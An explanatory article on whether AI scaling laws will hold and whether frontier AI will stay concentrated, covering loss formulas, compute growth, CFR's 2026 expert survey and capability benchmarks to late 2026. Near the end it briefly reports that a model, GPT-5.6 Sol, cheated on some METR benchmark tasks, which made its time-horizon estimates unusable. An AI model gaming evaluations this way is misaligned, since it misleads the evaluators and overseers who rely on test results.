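# Will AI scaling laws hold through the 2030s, and will frontier AI stay concentrated?

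## What are scaling laws, and what would it mean for them to hold?

In artificial intelligence, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training many small models, measuring how well each predicts text, and drawing a curve through the results. They then extend the curve to models much larger than any they have trained. Since 2020, developers have used these curves to decide how big a model to build and how much text to train it on.

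The phrase has since spread into foreign policy. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked experts how many actors will be able to build the most capable AI in 2035, and the answers clustered towards the low and high ends. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* suggests that the experts may disagree about whether scaling laws will hold, or may understand the "diffusion" of AI differently. Nobody can check either explanation until it is clear what "diffusion" means and what it would mean for scaling laws to hold.

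### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides its development into stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next predictions a little better. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Running the finished model is called inference. The classic scaling laws describe only pretraining.

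The loss measures a model's error in pretraining. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, measured in nats. A token the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats to the sum before averaging, and a token it gave one in ten adds 2.3. A model with a loss of 1.92 nats has about the same loss as one that gave every correct token a probability of 15 percent.

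Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, use a rule of thumb that has stuck. Each parameter costs about two operations per token for the prediction and four more for the correction, so training N parameters on D tokens takes

C ≈ 6·N·D.

For a model of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens that comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

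### The formula

In its simplest form the scaling law for compute is

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L0.

L is the loss and C is the training compute. L0 is the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is not fully predictable. For example, even a perfect model can predict the first token of a document only from how common each token is. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7 in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*.

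Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor; here, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. They advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on model size. A developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger.

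Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by building Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model from the compute example above, with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the disagreement to the fact that the 2020 study left the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of its count and used small models, where those parameters make up a large share of the total. The curve kept its general shape even though the recommended balance of size and data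 changed drastically.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with two inputs, which in slightly different letters reads

L(N, D) = L0 + P/N^p + Q/D^q.

The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. A developer with a fixed compute budget can shrink one only by enlarging the other. If we substitute D = C/(6N) and choose the N that gives the lowest total loss, the reducible loss is proportional to C to the power −pq/(p+q). With their estimates of p = 0.339 and q = 0.285, the exponent is −0.155. The one-line formula therefore assumes that the developer splits the budget well and has enough fresh text of the same kind.

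Now the example. To halve the reducible loss, C^(−α) has to fall by half, which means multiplying compute by 2^(1/α). For α = 0.155 that is 2^6.45, or 88, about 90 in round figures. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

| Compute, as a multiple of Chinchilla's | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.92 |
| 88 | 0.11 | 1.81 |
| 7,700 | 0.055 | 1.76 |
| 670,000 | 0.028 | 1.73 |

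Each row uses 88 times as much compute as the row above it and yields half the improvement. The shrinking improvements in the last column are consistent with the law, since every number in the table is calculated from it. Diminishing returns follow from the negative exponent, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out for the 2020 version, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The law would fail if, for example, a competently trained model with 88 times Chinchilla's compute had a reducible loss of 0.15 instead of the 0.11 the formula gives.

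That test is hard to apply because the constants are estimates. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from a published graph and found that the two-input formula, with its reported constants, fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the fit worse. The reported error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the original study had fewer than 500. With the corrected constants, Pearce and Song calculate an exponent of 0.178, which means that halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute. The correction also raises the estimated floor from 1.69 to 1.82. That change is slightly larger than the gain in the table from the first 88-fold increase in compute, so the amount of loss left to remove is quite uncertain.

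Theory does not settle the matter either. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that the reason loss follows a power law "remains unclear". "Law" here means a regularity observed over a certain range. Extrapolating beyond that range is uncertain, though it has worked fairly well so far.

### Effective compute

The constant A depends on how developers train their models. A better algorithm reaches the same loss with less compute, and researchers often treat the saving as extra compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If this year's methods need half as many FLOP as last year's to reach the same loss, a training run this year has twice the effective compute of a run last year that used the same number of FLOP.

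Effective compute at the frontier can therefore grow because developers spend more money, because each dollar buys more calculation (price-performance), or because algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly growth factors at 3.57 for spending, 1.4 for price-performance and 2.8 for algorithms. Multiplying the first two gives fivefold yearly growth in physical compute, and multiplying all three gives 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute.

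At that pace, an 88-fold increase, enough to halve the reducible loss, takes about 20 months. A developer with a fixed budget would gain only from cheaper chips and better shared algorithms, so the factor would drop to 3.9 a year and the same increase would take a little over three years. The growth factors come from older data, with the fivefold figure based on 2010 to 2022. For comparison, *AI scaling*, a November 2026 listing by the research group Epoch AI, shows OpenAI's compute spending growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

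Treating algorithmic progress as a single multiplier is a simplification. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point to evidence that much of this progress helps more at large scale than at small scale, and add that a company may keep its best methods secret. As a result, two developers with the same chips can have quite different amounts of effective compute.

### Three claims in one phrase

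The claim that scaling laws will hold often comes with a prediction about superintelligence, as it does in Segal's CFR article *The AI Balance of Power*. Segal describes scaling laws as the idea that performance rises at predictable rates with model size, data and computing power, and reports that many leaders of AI companies expect them to continue to hold. If they do, Segal writes, superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field, could arrive within three to five years.

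But the formula contains no dates and no mention of intelligence. To get from the curve to a forecast like that, one has to believe three separate things:

- the formula stays accurate at larger scale;
- the inputs keep growing at the recent pace;
- lower loss keeps turning into useful capability.

The best-known public test of the formula's accuracy is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was very close. This is decent evidence that the formula is accurate, because the forecast covered such a large increase in compute and used no partial results from the run, but it tested only one model on one measure, the loss on OpenAI's own code.

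Growth in the inputs is a scaling trend. It depends on budgets, chip factories, power supplies and research, and no fitted curve guarantees it. If investors cut funding, the formula would still hold, but developers would move along the curve more slowly.

The link from loss to usefulness is the least secure of the three. Fogelson and colleagues give an idealised argument for expecting such a link. Suppose an answer is right only if all of its T tokens are right, and each token is drawn independently. If the remaining loss per token on such answers is a small ℓ, the chance of a right answer is e^(−ℓT), and the error rate is roughly ℓT. Halving ℓ therefore halves the error rate, say from 10 percent to 5. It also doubles the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. The same improvement can look modest as a percentage score, because scores stop at 100, but large when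 measured by task length, which has no upper limit. This is why a fall in total loss from 1.92 to 1.81 may be worth paying for.

Performance on actual tasks is harder to predict. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, leaving out the 15 hardest. The forecasts were good for most of the problems, but the model did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The report says that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) says that models with equal pretraining loss tend to perform alike even when they differ in size or amount of data, but calls the relationship "far from absolute". *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a count by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39 percent of tasks improved reliably with scale. It also cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss did track capability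 across model sizes and designs, provided the pretraining data stayed the same. That condition is hard to meet in practice because developers keep changing their data.

To see how these claims differ, suppose a developer has trained Chinchilla and plans to train another model with 88 times as much compute within two years. The developer expects the new model to reach a loss of 1.81 and to be much better.

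In one scenario, the money comes late, and the training run finishes after four years with a loss of 1.81. The formula predicted that loss correctly and the run produces the better model, but the inputs did not grow on schedule.

In another scenario, the compute is available on time, but the model's loss is 1.85, higher than the formula predicts. The formula has failed at this scale, yet the model is still better than Chinchilla because each reduction in loss improved its performance.

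A new chemistry model could stay within its planned budget and reach its predicted loss, yet be no more useful to chemists than the previous model. Something like this may happen in practice. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) warns that when the pretraining data differ a lot from the eventual task, a lower loss need not mean that a model has learned anything useful for that task.

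Capability can also rise without gains from pretraining. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from inference compute, the computation a model does while someone is using it, such as working through intermediate steps before it answers. They accordingly extend "scaling laws" in their glossary to cover resources used in inference as well as in training. Two experts could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether scaling laws are holding, if one means the 2022 formula and the other means the overall rise in AI capability.

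### Frontier AI, and who can be said to have it

Frontier AI is the most capable AI that exists at a given moment. When OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in March 2023, a score in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam was a frontier result. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues note, the best systems were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. A developer that matches GPT-4 today has reached the frontier of 2023. Researchers call this gap the lag, meaning the number of months since the leaders were at the follower's current level. CFR's survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, uses the same moving standard and asks respondents to think of frontier capabilities "as they would exist at the time in question", so a country that could build 2026's best model in 2035 would not qualify.

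Having frontier AI can mean building it, running it or buying access to it, and these require very different resources. Building means training the model oneself, which Bengio and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. Running a model requires its weights (the trained parameters) and suitable hardware, but no training run. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and running it takes little compute compared with training it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so training Chinchilla used as much compute as generating about four trillion tokens with the finished model. Buying access requires neither weights nor chips, because the model runs on the developer's servers, but the developer can change the terms or end the service.

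Concentration and diffusion here refer only to how many actors can build frontier AI. It is concentrated if two or three can, diffused if dozens can, and somewhere in between if ten can. The two ends match those of CFR's scale, which runs from "2-3 actors capable of building frontier systems" to "dozens of actors with independent frontier development capacity".

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, spreads capability cheaply, even from models whose weights are secret. Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs a stronger model to copy. A developer that relies on it can follow the frontier closely for years without having the independent capacity that CFR's wording requires. A survey respondent thinking of downloads, subscriptions or copied models could expect wide diffusion in 2035 while still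 expecting the same two or three companies to do all the frontier training.

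## What do experts predict about who will build frontier AI in 2035?

The experts in CFR's survey split almost evenly. Forty-six percent expected frontier AI to be concentrated in 2035, with two or three actors able to build it, and 54 percent expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to. Only 10 percent answered near the middle. CFR collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and published the results on 30 July in a report by Jessica Brandt, Adam Segal, Jacob Wentz and Zoë Moore.

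### The question and the scale

CFR asked, "By 2035, how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" Respondents answered on a slider labeled only at its ends, with two or three actors at one end and dozens at the other. Someone who expected ten actors had to judge where to set the slider.

CFR's results report is inconsistent about which end of the slider meant concentration. According to its notes on the data, the slider ran from 0 for highly concentrated to 100 for widely distributed, but in the passage on age, CFR counts scores above 50 as concentration. CFR seems to have reversed the scale for presentation, as it evidently did with another slider, on how coherent the international governance of AI will be. On that slider 0 meant full coherence, yet CFR cites an average of 32 as a sign that respondents expected little coherence. The simplest reading is that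 0 meant concentration when people answered, so the median of 67 that CFR gives for respondents aged 35 to 49 would be 33 on the original slider. The 46 and 54 percent figures are easier to interpret because CFR says which camp each describes.

CFR appears to have split respondents into the two camps at 50 on the slider. If so, the 46 percent includes everyone who leaned towards concentration, whether they had three builders in mind or eight.

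The survey cannot show which camp is larger among experts in general. Even a random sample of 362 people would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and 54 percent is only four points above half. The gap in the middle is much clearer. CFR found about 10 percent of answers between 40 and 60, half of what an even spread along the slider would produce. The slider format alone probably did not push people to the ends, since answers on the governance slider, which worked the same way, formed one broad cluster around 30.

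A respondent who gave an answer near one end, such as two or three builders, may have considered it the most likely outcome but still doubted it considerably. CFR asked separately how confident people were, on a five-step scale from "not confident" to "extremely confident", and reports "a high degree of epistemic humility".

### Who the experts were

CFR recruited respondents by emailing its individual and corporate members and the members of the Council of Councils, its network of foreign policy institutes around the world. CFR has more than five thousand individual members, all US citizens or permanent residents who have applied for citizenship, according to its *Individual Membership*. More than one hundred companies belong to its corporate programme, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). If CFR emailed every individual member, at most about 7 percent of them replied, and people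 with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

The group had deep knowledge of foreign policy and more mixed knowledge of AI. Of the 232 people who described their background, 28 percent worked mainly in international relations or security studies and 17 percent, about 40 people, in AI or computer science. One in ten worked at an AI lab or an AI infrastructure company. On a scale of one to five, 39 percent rated their own familiarity with technical developments in AI at four or five, compared with 73 percent for international relations. Fifty-five percent used language models at work every day.

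Of the respondents, 84 percent were based in North America, 5 percent in Europe and 3 percent, about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific, although CFR describes them as voices from around the world. The survey therefore includes very little opinion from inside China, the country with the best chance of challenging American developers. CFR says it wanted expert expectations and was not trying to represent the wider population.

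Many people also did not finish the questionnaire. Of the 362, 237 addressed all four sections and 119 answered only the first two. The slider and the questions about future events were in the first two sections, so they have larger samples than the later questions about great powers and economic gains, which about 240 people answered.

### The split by age

Younger respondents were much more likely to expect concentration. The share was 61 percent among the 65 people aged 35 to 49, 53 percent among the 64 aged 50 to 64, and 32 percent among the 95 aged 65 or over. In groups of this size, chance could easily produce the 8-point gap between the first two groups, but would very rarely produce the 29-point gap between the first and last.

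The three groups combined come to 46 percent, the same as the whole survey. This is weak evidence that people who left before giving their age had similar views on this question to those who stayed.

The age mix decides which camp has the majority. People aged 65 and over made up 41 percent of those who gave an age, and without them, 57 percent of the remaining respondents in these groups expected concentration. CFR's panel is not unusual in leaning old. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of its 447 geopolitical forecasters were over 50.

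CFR doesn't explain the age gap. Older respondents may have seen more technologies go from expensive to cheap, or younger ones may be more likely to work with AI companies. Comparing AI researchers with diplomats of the same age could test the second explanation, but CFR's written results break down the predictions about capability only by age.

### Events that would shift the estimates

CFR also asked respondents how each of seven events would change their estimates if it happened within the next three years. The table gives the main answer reported for each event.

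| Event | Effect on who can build frontier AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source release that matches the frontier | Diffusion | More than 65% |
| Global South coalition that trains its own frontier-class models | Diffusion | More than 65% |
| Nationalisation of a leading AI lab | Concentration | More than 60% |
| Serious AI accident or security incident | Concentration | More than 60% |
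| Military conflict or acute crisis between the US and China | Concentration | 53% |
| Binding international treaty on AI | Concentration | 43% |
| Large protests against AI | Minimal | 54% |

The answer on a US–China conflict surprised CFR, because the two countries already compete fiercely. It suggests the reason is that both governments would invest more in AI and guard their advances more closely. For the treaty, CFR wonders whether respondents were thinking of Cold War arms control, which tried to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. In both cases, governments would change the number of builders whether or not scaling laws held. Even respondents who expected protests to have some effect were divided, with 25 percent choosing diffusion and 22 percent concentration.

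The answer on the Global South, a loose term for developing countries, nearly follows from CFR's description of the event. That description includes a coalition of states starting to train frontier-class models independently of the US and China, which would add a builder by definition.

An open-source release would have a less clear effect on the number of builders. If it came from a new developer, that number would rise by one, but everyone else could run the model and not train its successor. Respondents who expected such a release to spread frontier capability may have thought that other developers would learn from it, or they may have been counting users as well as builders.

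These answers show only how people thought the events would matter. CFR asked how likely just one of the seven was, the binding treaty, in a later question, and the written results give no figures for the answers.

### Countries or companies?

CFR did not define "actor" in the slider question, so respondents who expect the same future could give different answers. For example, two respondents might both expect that five American companies and three Chinese companies will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. The one who counts companies would see eight actors and might put the slider some way from the concentrated end, while the one who counts countries would see two and put it right at that end.

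CFR's wording leaves unclear whether its scenarios concern only states or also companies. Its results report describes diffusion as reaching "dozens of states and nonstate actors", which includes companies. But its scenario names suggest a world of states. CFR calls concentrated capability "Regulated Bipolarity" if governance is coherent and "Contested Hegemony" if it is fragmented.

A later question came closer to separating countries from companies. It asked which description best fitted the frontier AI landscape most likely by 2035, and offered these options:

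- a US–China duopoly with a substantial gap over everyone else;
- a US–China duopoly with several near-peer states;
- "genuine multipolarity", with five or more actors at or near the frontier;
- US dominance, with China far behind;
- Chinese dominance, with the US far behind;
- some other arrangement.

CFR's written results don't include figures for this question, which is unfortunate because the answers could be compared with the slider responses. If many people who expected dozens of builders also chose a duopoly with a substantial gap, they were probably counting companies within the two countries or thinking of who would use AI. If they chose multipolarity, their two answers would be much more consistent.

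The nearest published result is about diplomacy. A plurality of respondents thought a US–China agreement was the most likely route to a binding international framework for AI, which CFR attributes to the two countries' technological and political capabilities. Respondents could hold this view and still expect other countries to have frontier developers.

### How CFR explains the split

CFR's results report suggests only that the split between the two camps "could reflect" disagreement about scaling laws and different understandings of diffusion.

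Brandt and Segal are more definite in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. They write that the polarisation "likely reflects two incompatible views on how AI will develop", and do not mention the possibility that people understood diffusion differently. One camp, they say, expects scaling laws to hold, which would keep frontier development too expensive for all but a few developers. The other expects new kinds of model, better algorithms, better chips or some other breakthrough to make frontier models smaller and cheaper, so that many more developers could build them.

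The two camps' views are not necessarily incompatible, since chips and algorithms can improve while the scaling formula stays accurate. But the camps could well expect different costs.

Segal connected cost with concentration in the essay on the AI balance of power, which CFR put online before the survey results. Segal argued that if frontier models continue to need huge amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if advanced AI can also speed up its own development, the gap between the AI powers and their followers could widen, and "middle AI powers" such as India, Japan and the European Union would never catch up. The explanation of the survey includes cost but leaves out self-improvement, although a respondent could expect concentration mainly because of self-improvement.

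CFR did not ask respondents about scaling laws, the future cost of training or the pace of algorithmic progress. Respondents could raise these subjects in optional comment boxes, but neither the results report nor Brandt and Segal's article cites any comments in support of the scaling explanation. That explanation is Brandt and Segal's interpretation of two clusters of responses on a slider. The alternative explanation is also an interpretation, because CFR did not ask respondents what they understood by "diffusion".

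The answers on economic gains indicate that not everyone who predicted diffusion meant that the benefits of AI would spread. Brandt and Segal report that 68 percent of respondents expected productivity gains to be concentrated among advanced economies or a small number of private actors. If the share who predicted diffusion was also 54 percent among the people who answered this later question, at least 22 percent of them expected both diffused capability and concentrated gains.

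Brandt and Segal also report that 64 percent of respondents thought the Global South would benefit meaningfully only if there were a fundamental shift in how AI is built, away from models that need enormous amounts of data, energy and compute, but the survey question was much less specific. CFR asked what the most likely mechanism would be if new development pathways did emerge for the Global South. Three of the four choices were poorer countries bargaining with the major AI powers, rich countries and labs deliberately sharing benefits, and the Global South building its own infrastructure. The 64 percent seem to have picked the fourth, in which AI becomes "a general-purpose technology accessible at low cost". A respondent could pick that while expecting two or three companies to train enormous models and sell access to them cheaply. Scaling laws could then hold and frontier AI would stay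 concentrated, even though people in poorer countries could afford to use it.

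## Does more compute still buy better models?

Brandt and Segal's explanation of the split among CFR's experts depends on more compute continuing to make models more capable. If it stopped doing so, the expense of frontier training would no longer keep followers out. In late 2024 many people thought the gains from compute were starting to run out. Models have kept improving since, and faster on several measures. But developers now put a lot of their compute into reinforcement learning and inference as well as pretraining, and the returns look quite different across the three.

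### Pretraining and the "scaling wall"

On the pretraining curve, loss keeps falling, but each further reduction takes more compute. So the "scaling wall" dispute of 2024 and 2025 was mostly about whether these reductions still produced noticeably better models, and whether developers would run out of text.

*AI Scaling Myths* is a June 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and its introduction appears in the blog post *Problems with so-called AI scaling laws* (2024). They argued that people had misread scaling research as showing that AI progress is predictable, that developers were already near the limit of high-quality training data, and that the market was pushing developers toward smaller models. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental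 work.

Within months the news seemed to support them. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor) describes three reports in quick succession, from The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a prominent advocate of scaling, was among the insiders who changed their position. In February 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus declared that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) estimates that the industry had bet about half a trillion dollars on scaling.

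Defenders of scaling allowed for diminishing returns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that same month that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that account, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes the results of scaling as astonishing, but argues that the laws behind them imply very poor returns on each extra unit of compute. The two sides agreed more than their rhetoric suggested about how returns diminish, but disagreed about whether the next increase in resources was worth the cost.

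GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released at the end of February 2025 as its largest model to date, was the obvious test of whether more compute still buys better models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines at least four benchmark scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks, into a single scale with no ceiling. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, two points above the trend of 135.6 for models of its type on its release date. That gap means little, because GPT-4.5 is one of the ten models that define the trend line and its margin of error includes the line. But the score gives no sign that larger models had stopped improving either. GPT-4.5 looked disappointing mainly because OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had scored 142.7 two months earlier. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

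A later version of the sceptical case rests on small models that beat big ones. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, which *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarises, the AI researcher Sara Hooker points out that Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon, with 180 billion. Llama 3 also scores higher on the ECI, at 116 to 112. However, Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute, despite being 22 times larger. Better data and methods made up for that fivefold difference, which is impressive, but that doesn't mean Meta would have gained nothing by applying the same methods with more compute.

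Less public evidence about pretraining has been available since then. Outsiders can see the test scores of 2026's frontier models but generally not their pretraining losses, so they cannot check whether the 2022 formula still fits at that scale.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits maths and programming because a program can check the model's answers and reward the correct ones. Researchers measure the gain from extra compute by the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve problems the model did not see in training.

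Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on plotting such curves. Every 100 training steps they gave the model 1,000 unseen maths problems, with 16 attempts at each. An S-shaped curve fitted the results more stably than a power law did:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

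R is the pass rate after the model has trained with compute C, R0 is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61 and a B of about 2. With B = 2, the model makes 80 percent of its possible gain by twice Cmid and 94 percent by four times Cmid. Near the ceiling, halving the remaining gap takes about 1.4 times the compute, while halving the reducible loss in pretraining takes 50 to 90 times. A run on one model and one set of problems therefore makes most of its gain early, and further compute adds little.

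But developers can raise the ceiling. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model reason at greater length slowed early progress but raised the final level. A larger base model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. If that pattern holds at the frontier, pretraining still matters a great deal, because it determines how much a developer can gain from reinforcement learning.

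Khatri and colleagues fitted one of these curves to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. Their prediction covered only a doubling of compute, a much easier test than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which covered a ten-thousandfold increase. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted its data about equally well, and neither was consistently better at predicting later results across training runs and benchmarks. The straight line has no ceiling, so the ceiling of a fitted S-curve is not a measured limit.

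The cost of compute may slow progress before any technical limit does. According to Khatri and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used only 3.75 percent as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on pretraining, and OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Starting from DeepSeek's share, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only about a third to total training compute. A second tenfold increase would make reinforcement learning use almost four times as much compute as pretraining. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 probably came from the early increases that added little to the total, which developers can make only once.

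### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Reinforcement learning might also run out for a deeper reason, if it only brings out what pretraining has already put into the model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

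1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model (one that has only been pretrained) with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each try will probably fail if it gets only one, but it has a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. The further-trained models did better on a single try, but with many tries the base models could solve some problems that the further-trained models could not. The study concluded that every line of reasoning the further-trained models used was already present in the base models.

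*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a plausible mechanism for this. A model learns from its own successful attempts, so it learns nothing from problems it never solves. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can make previously unsolved problems solvable with the same number of attempts. Khatri and colleagues also cite a 2025 study, ProRL, in which 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning led a small model to solution strategies beyond its base model's abilities. So the limit found in 2025 seems to apply to standard training methods and may not be general.

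Whether the base model could already do a task also matters less as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, all of which must go right, and reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step from 90 to 99 percent. The chance of completing the whole task rises from less than one in a billion to about one in seven. The base model could in principle already do the task, but it would succeed too rarely for anyone to get a result from it.

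Results from 2026 also suggest that the limit, if it exists, is a long way off. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions a mathematical problem that stood for 87 years until AI helped settle it. This does not refute the pass@k result, since a base model might have found the same argument in an enormous number of attempts, and better pretraining may partly explain the success. But a method that could only refine what base models already did fairly often would be unlikely to contribute to such a result.

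### Inference compute

Researchers measure returns to inference compute by keeping the model fixed and letting it reason for longer or make more attempts at each problem. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, showed accuracy on a maths contest rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, so each further gain of a few points required multiplying the compute.

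The pass@k formula helps explain why. With more attempts, the chance of solving a single problem rises and then levels off. But the problems in a benchmark vary widely in difficulty, so the average keeps rising as the model starts to solve harder problems after the easier ones. The average levels off once the only unsolved problems are ones the model almost never solves.

More attempts at a problem help only if there is a way to tell which one is right. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software problems. The share it solved at least once rose from 16 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. For software, automatic tests can pick out the correct program. Where no such check existed, the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most common one, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.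 Extra inference compute, like reinforcement learning, therefore favors work with checkable answers. Unlike the cost of training, its cost recurs with every use.

### Capability trends to December 2026

Three widely used measures show how much better models have become.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 136.6 (o1-mini, September 2024) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
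| METR's 50 percent time horizon | About 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, up from 6 points a year before then, according to Epoch AI. In the data to 1 September 2026, no model had passed Claude Fable 5's June score. That left the record about two points below the trend line in mid-August, within the line's normal scatter.

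METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the recorded or estimated time it would take a skilled person, and most of the tasks are in software. METR (2026) reports that the length models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. METR's measure and the ECI roughly agree. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a sceptical essay from November 2026, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points go with one doubling of the task length that models complete 80 percent of the time. At 14 points a year, that is a doubling about every four months.

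The time horizon has become hard to measure, however. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March it was already about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had very few tasks that long, and in January it had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated on some of the tests. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates of the model's time horizon as 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

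Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A modest improvement can therefore take a model from 3 minutes to 30, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. This makes earlier growth through the short range look less impressive, but it does not weaken the more recent gains, which came at lengths of several hours.

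In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

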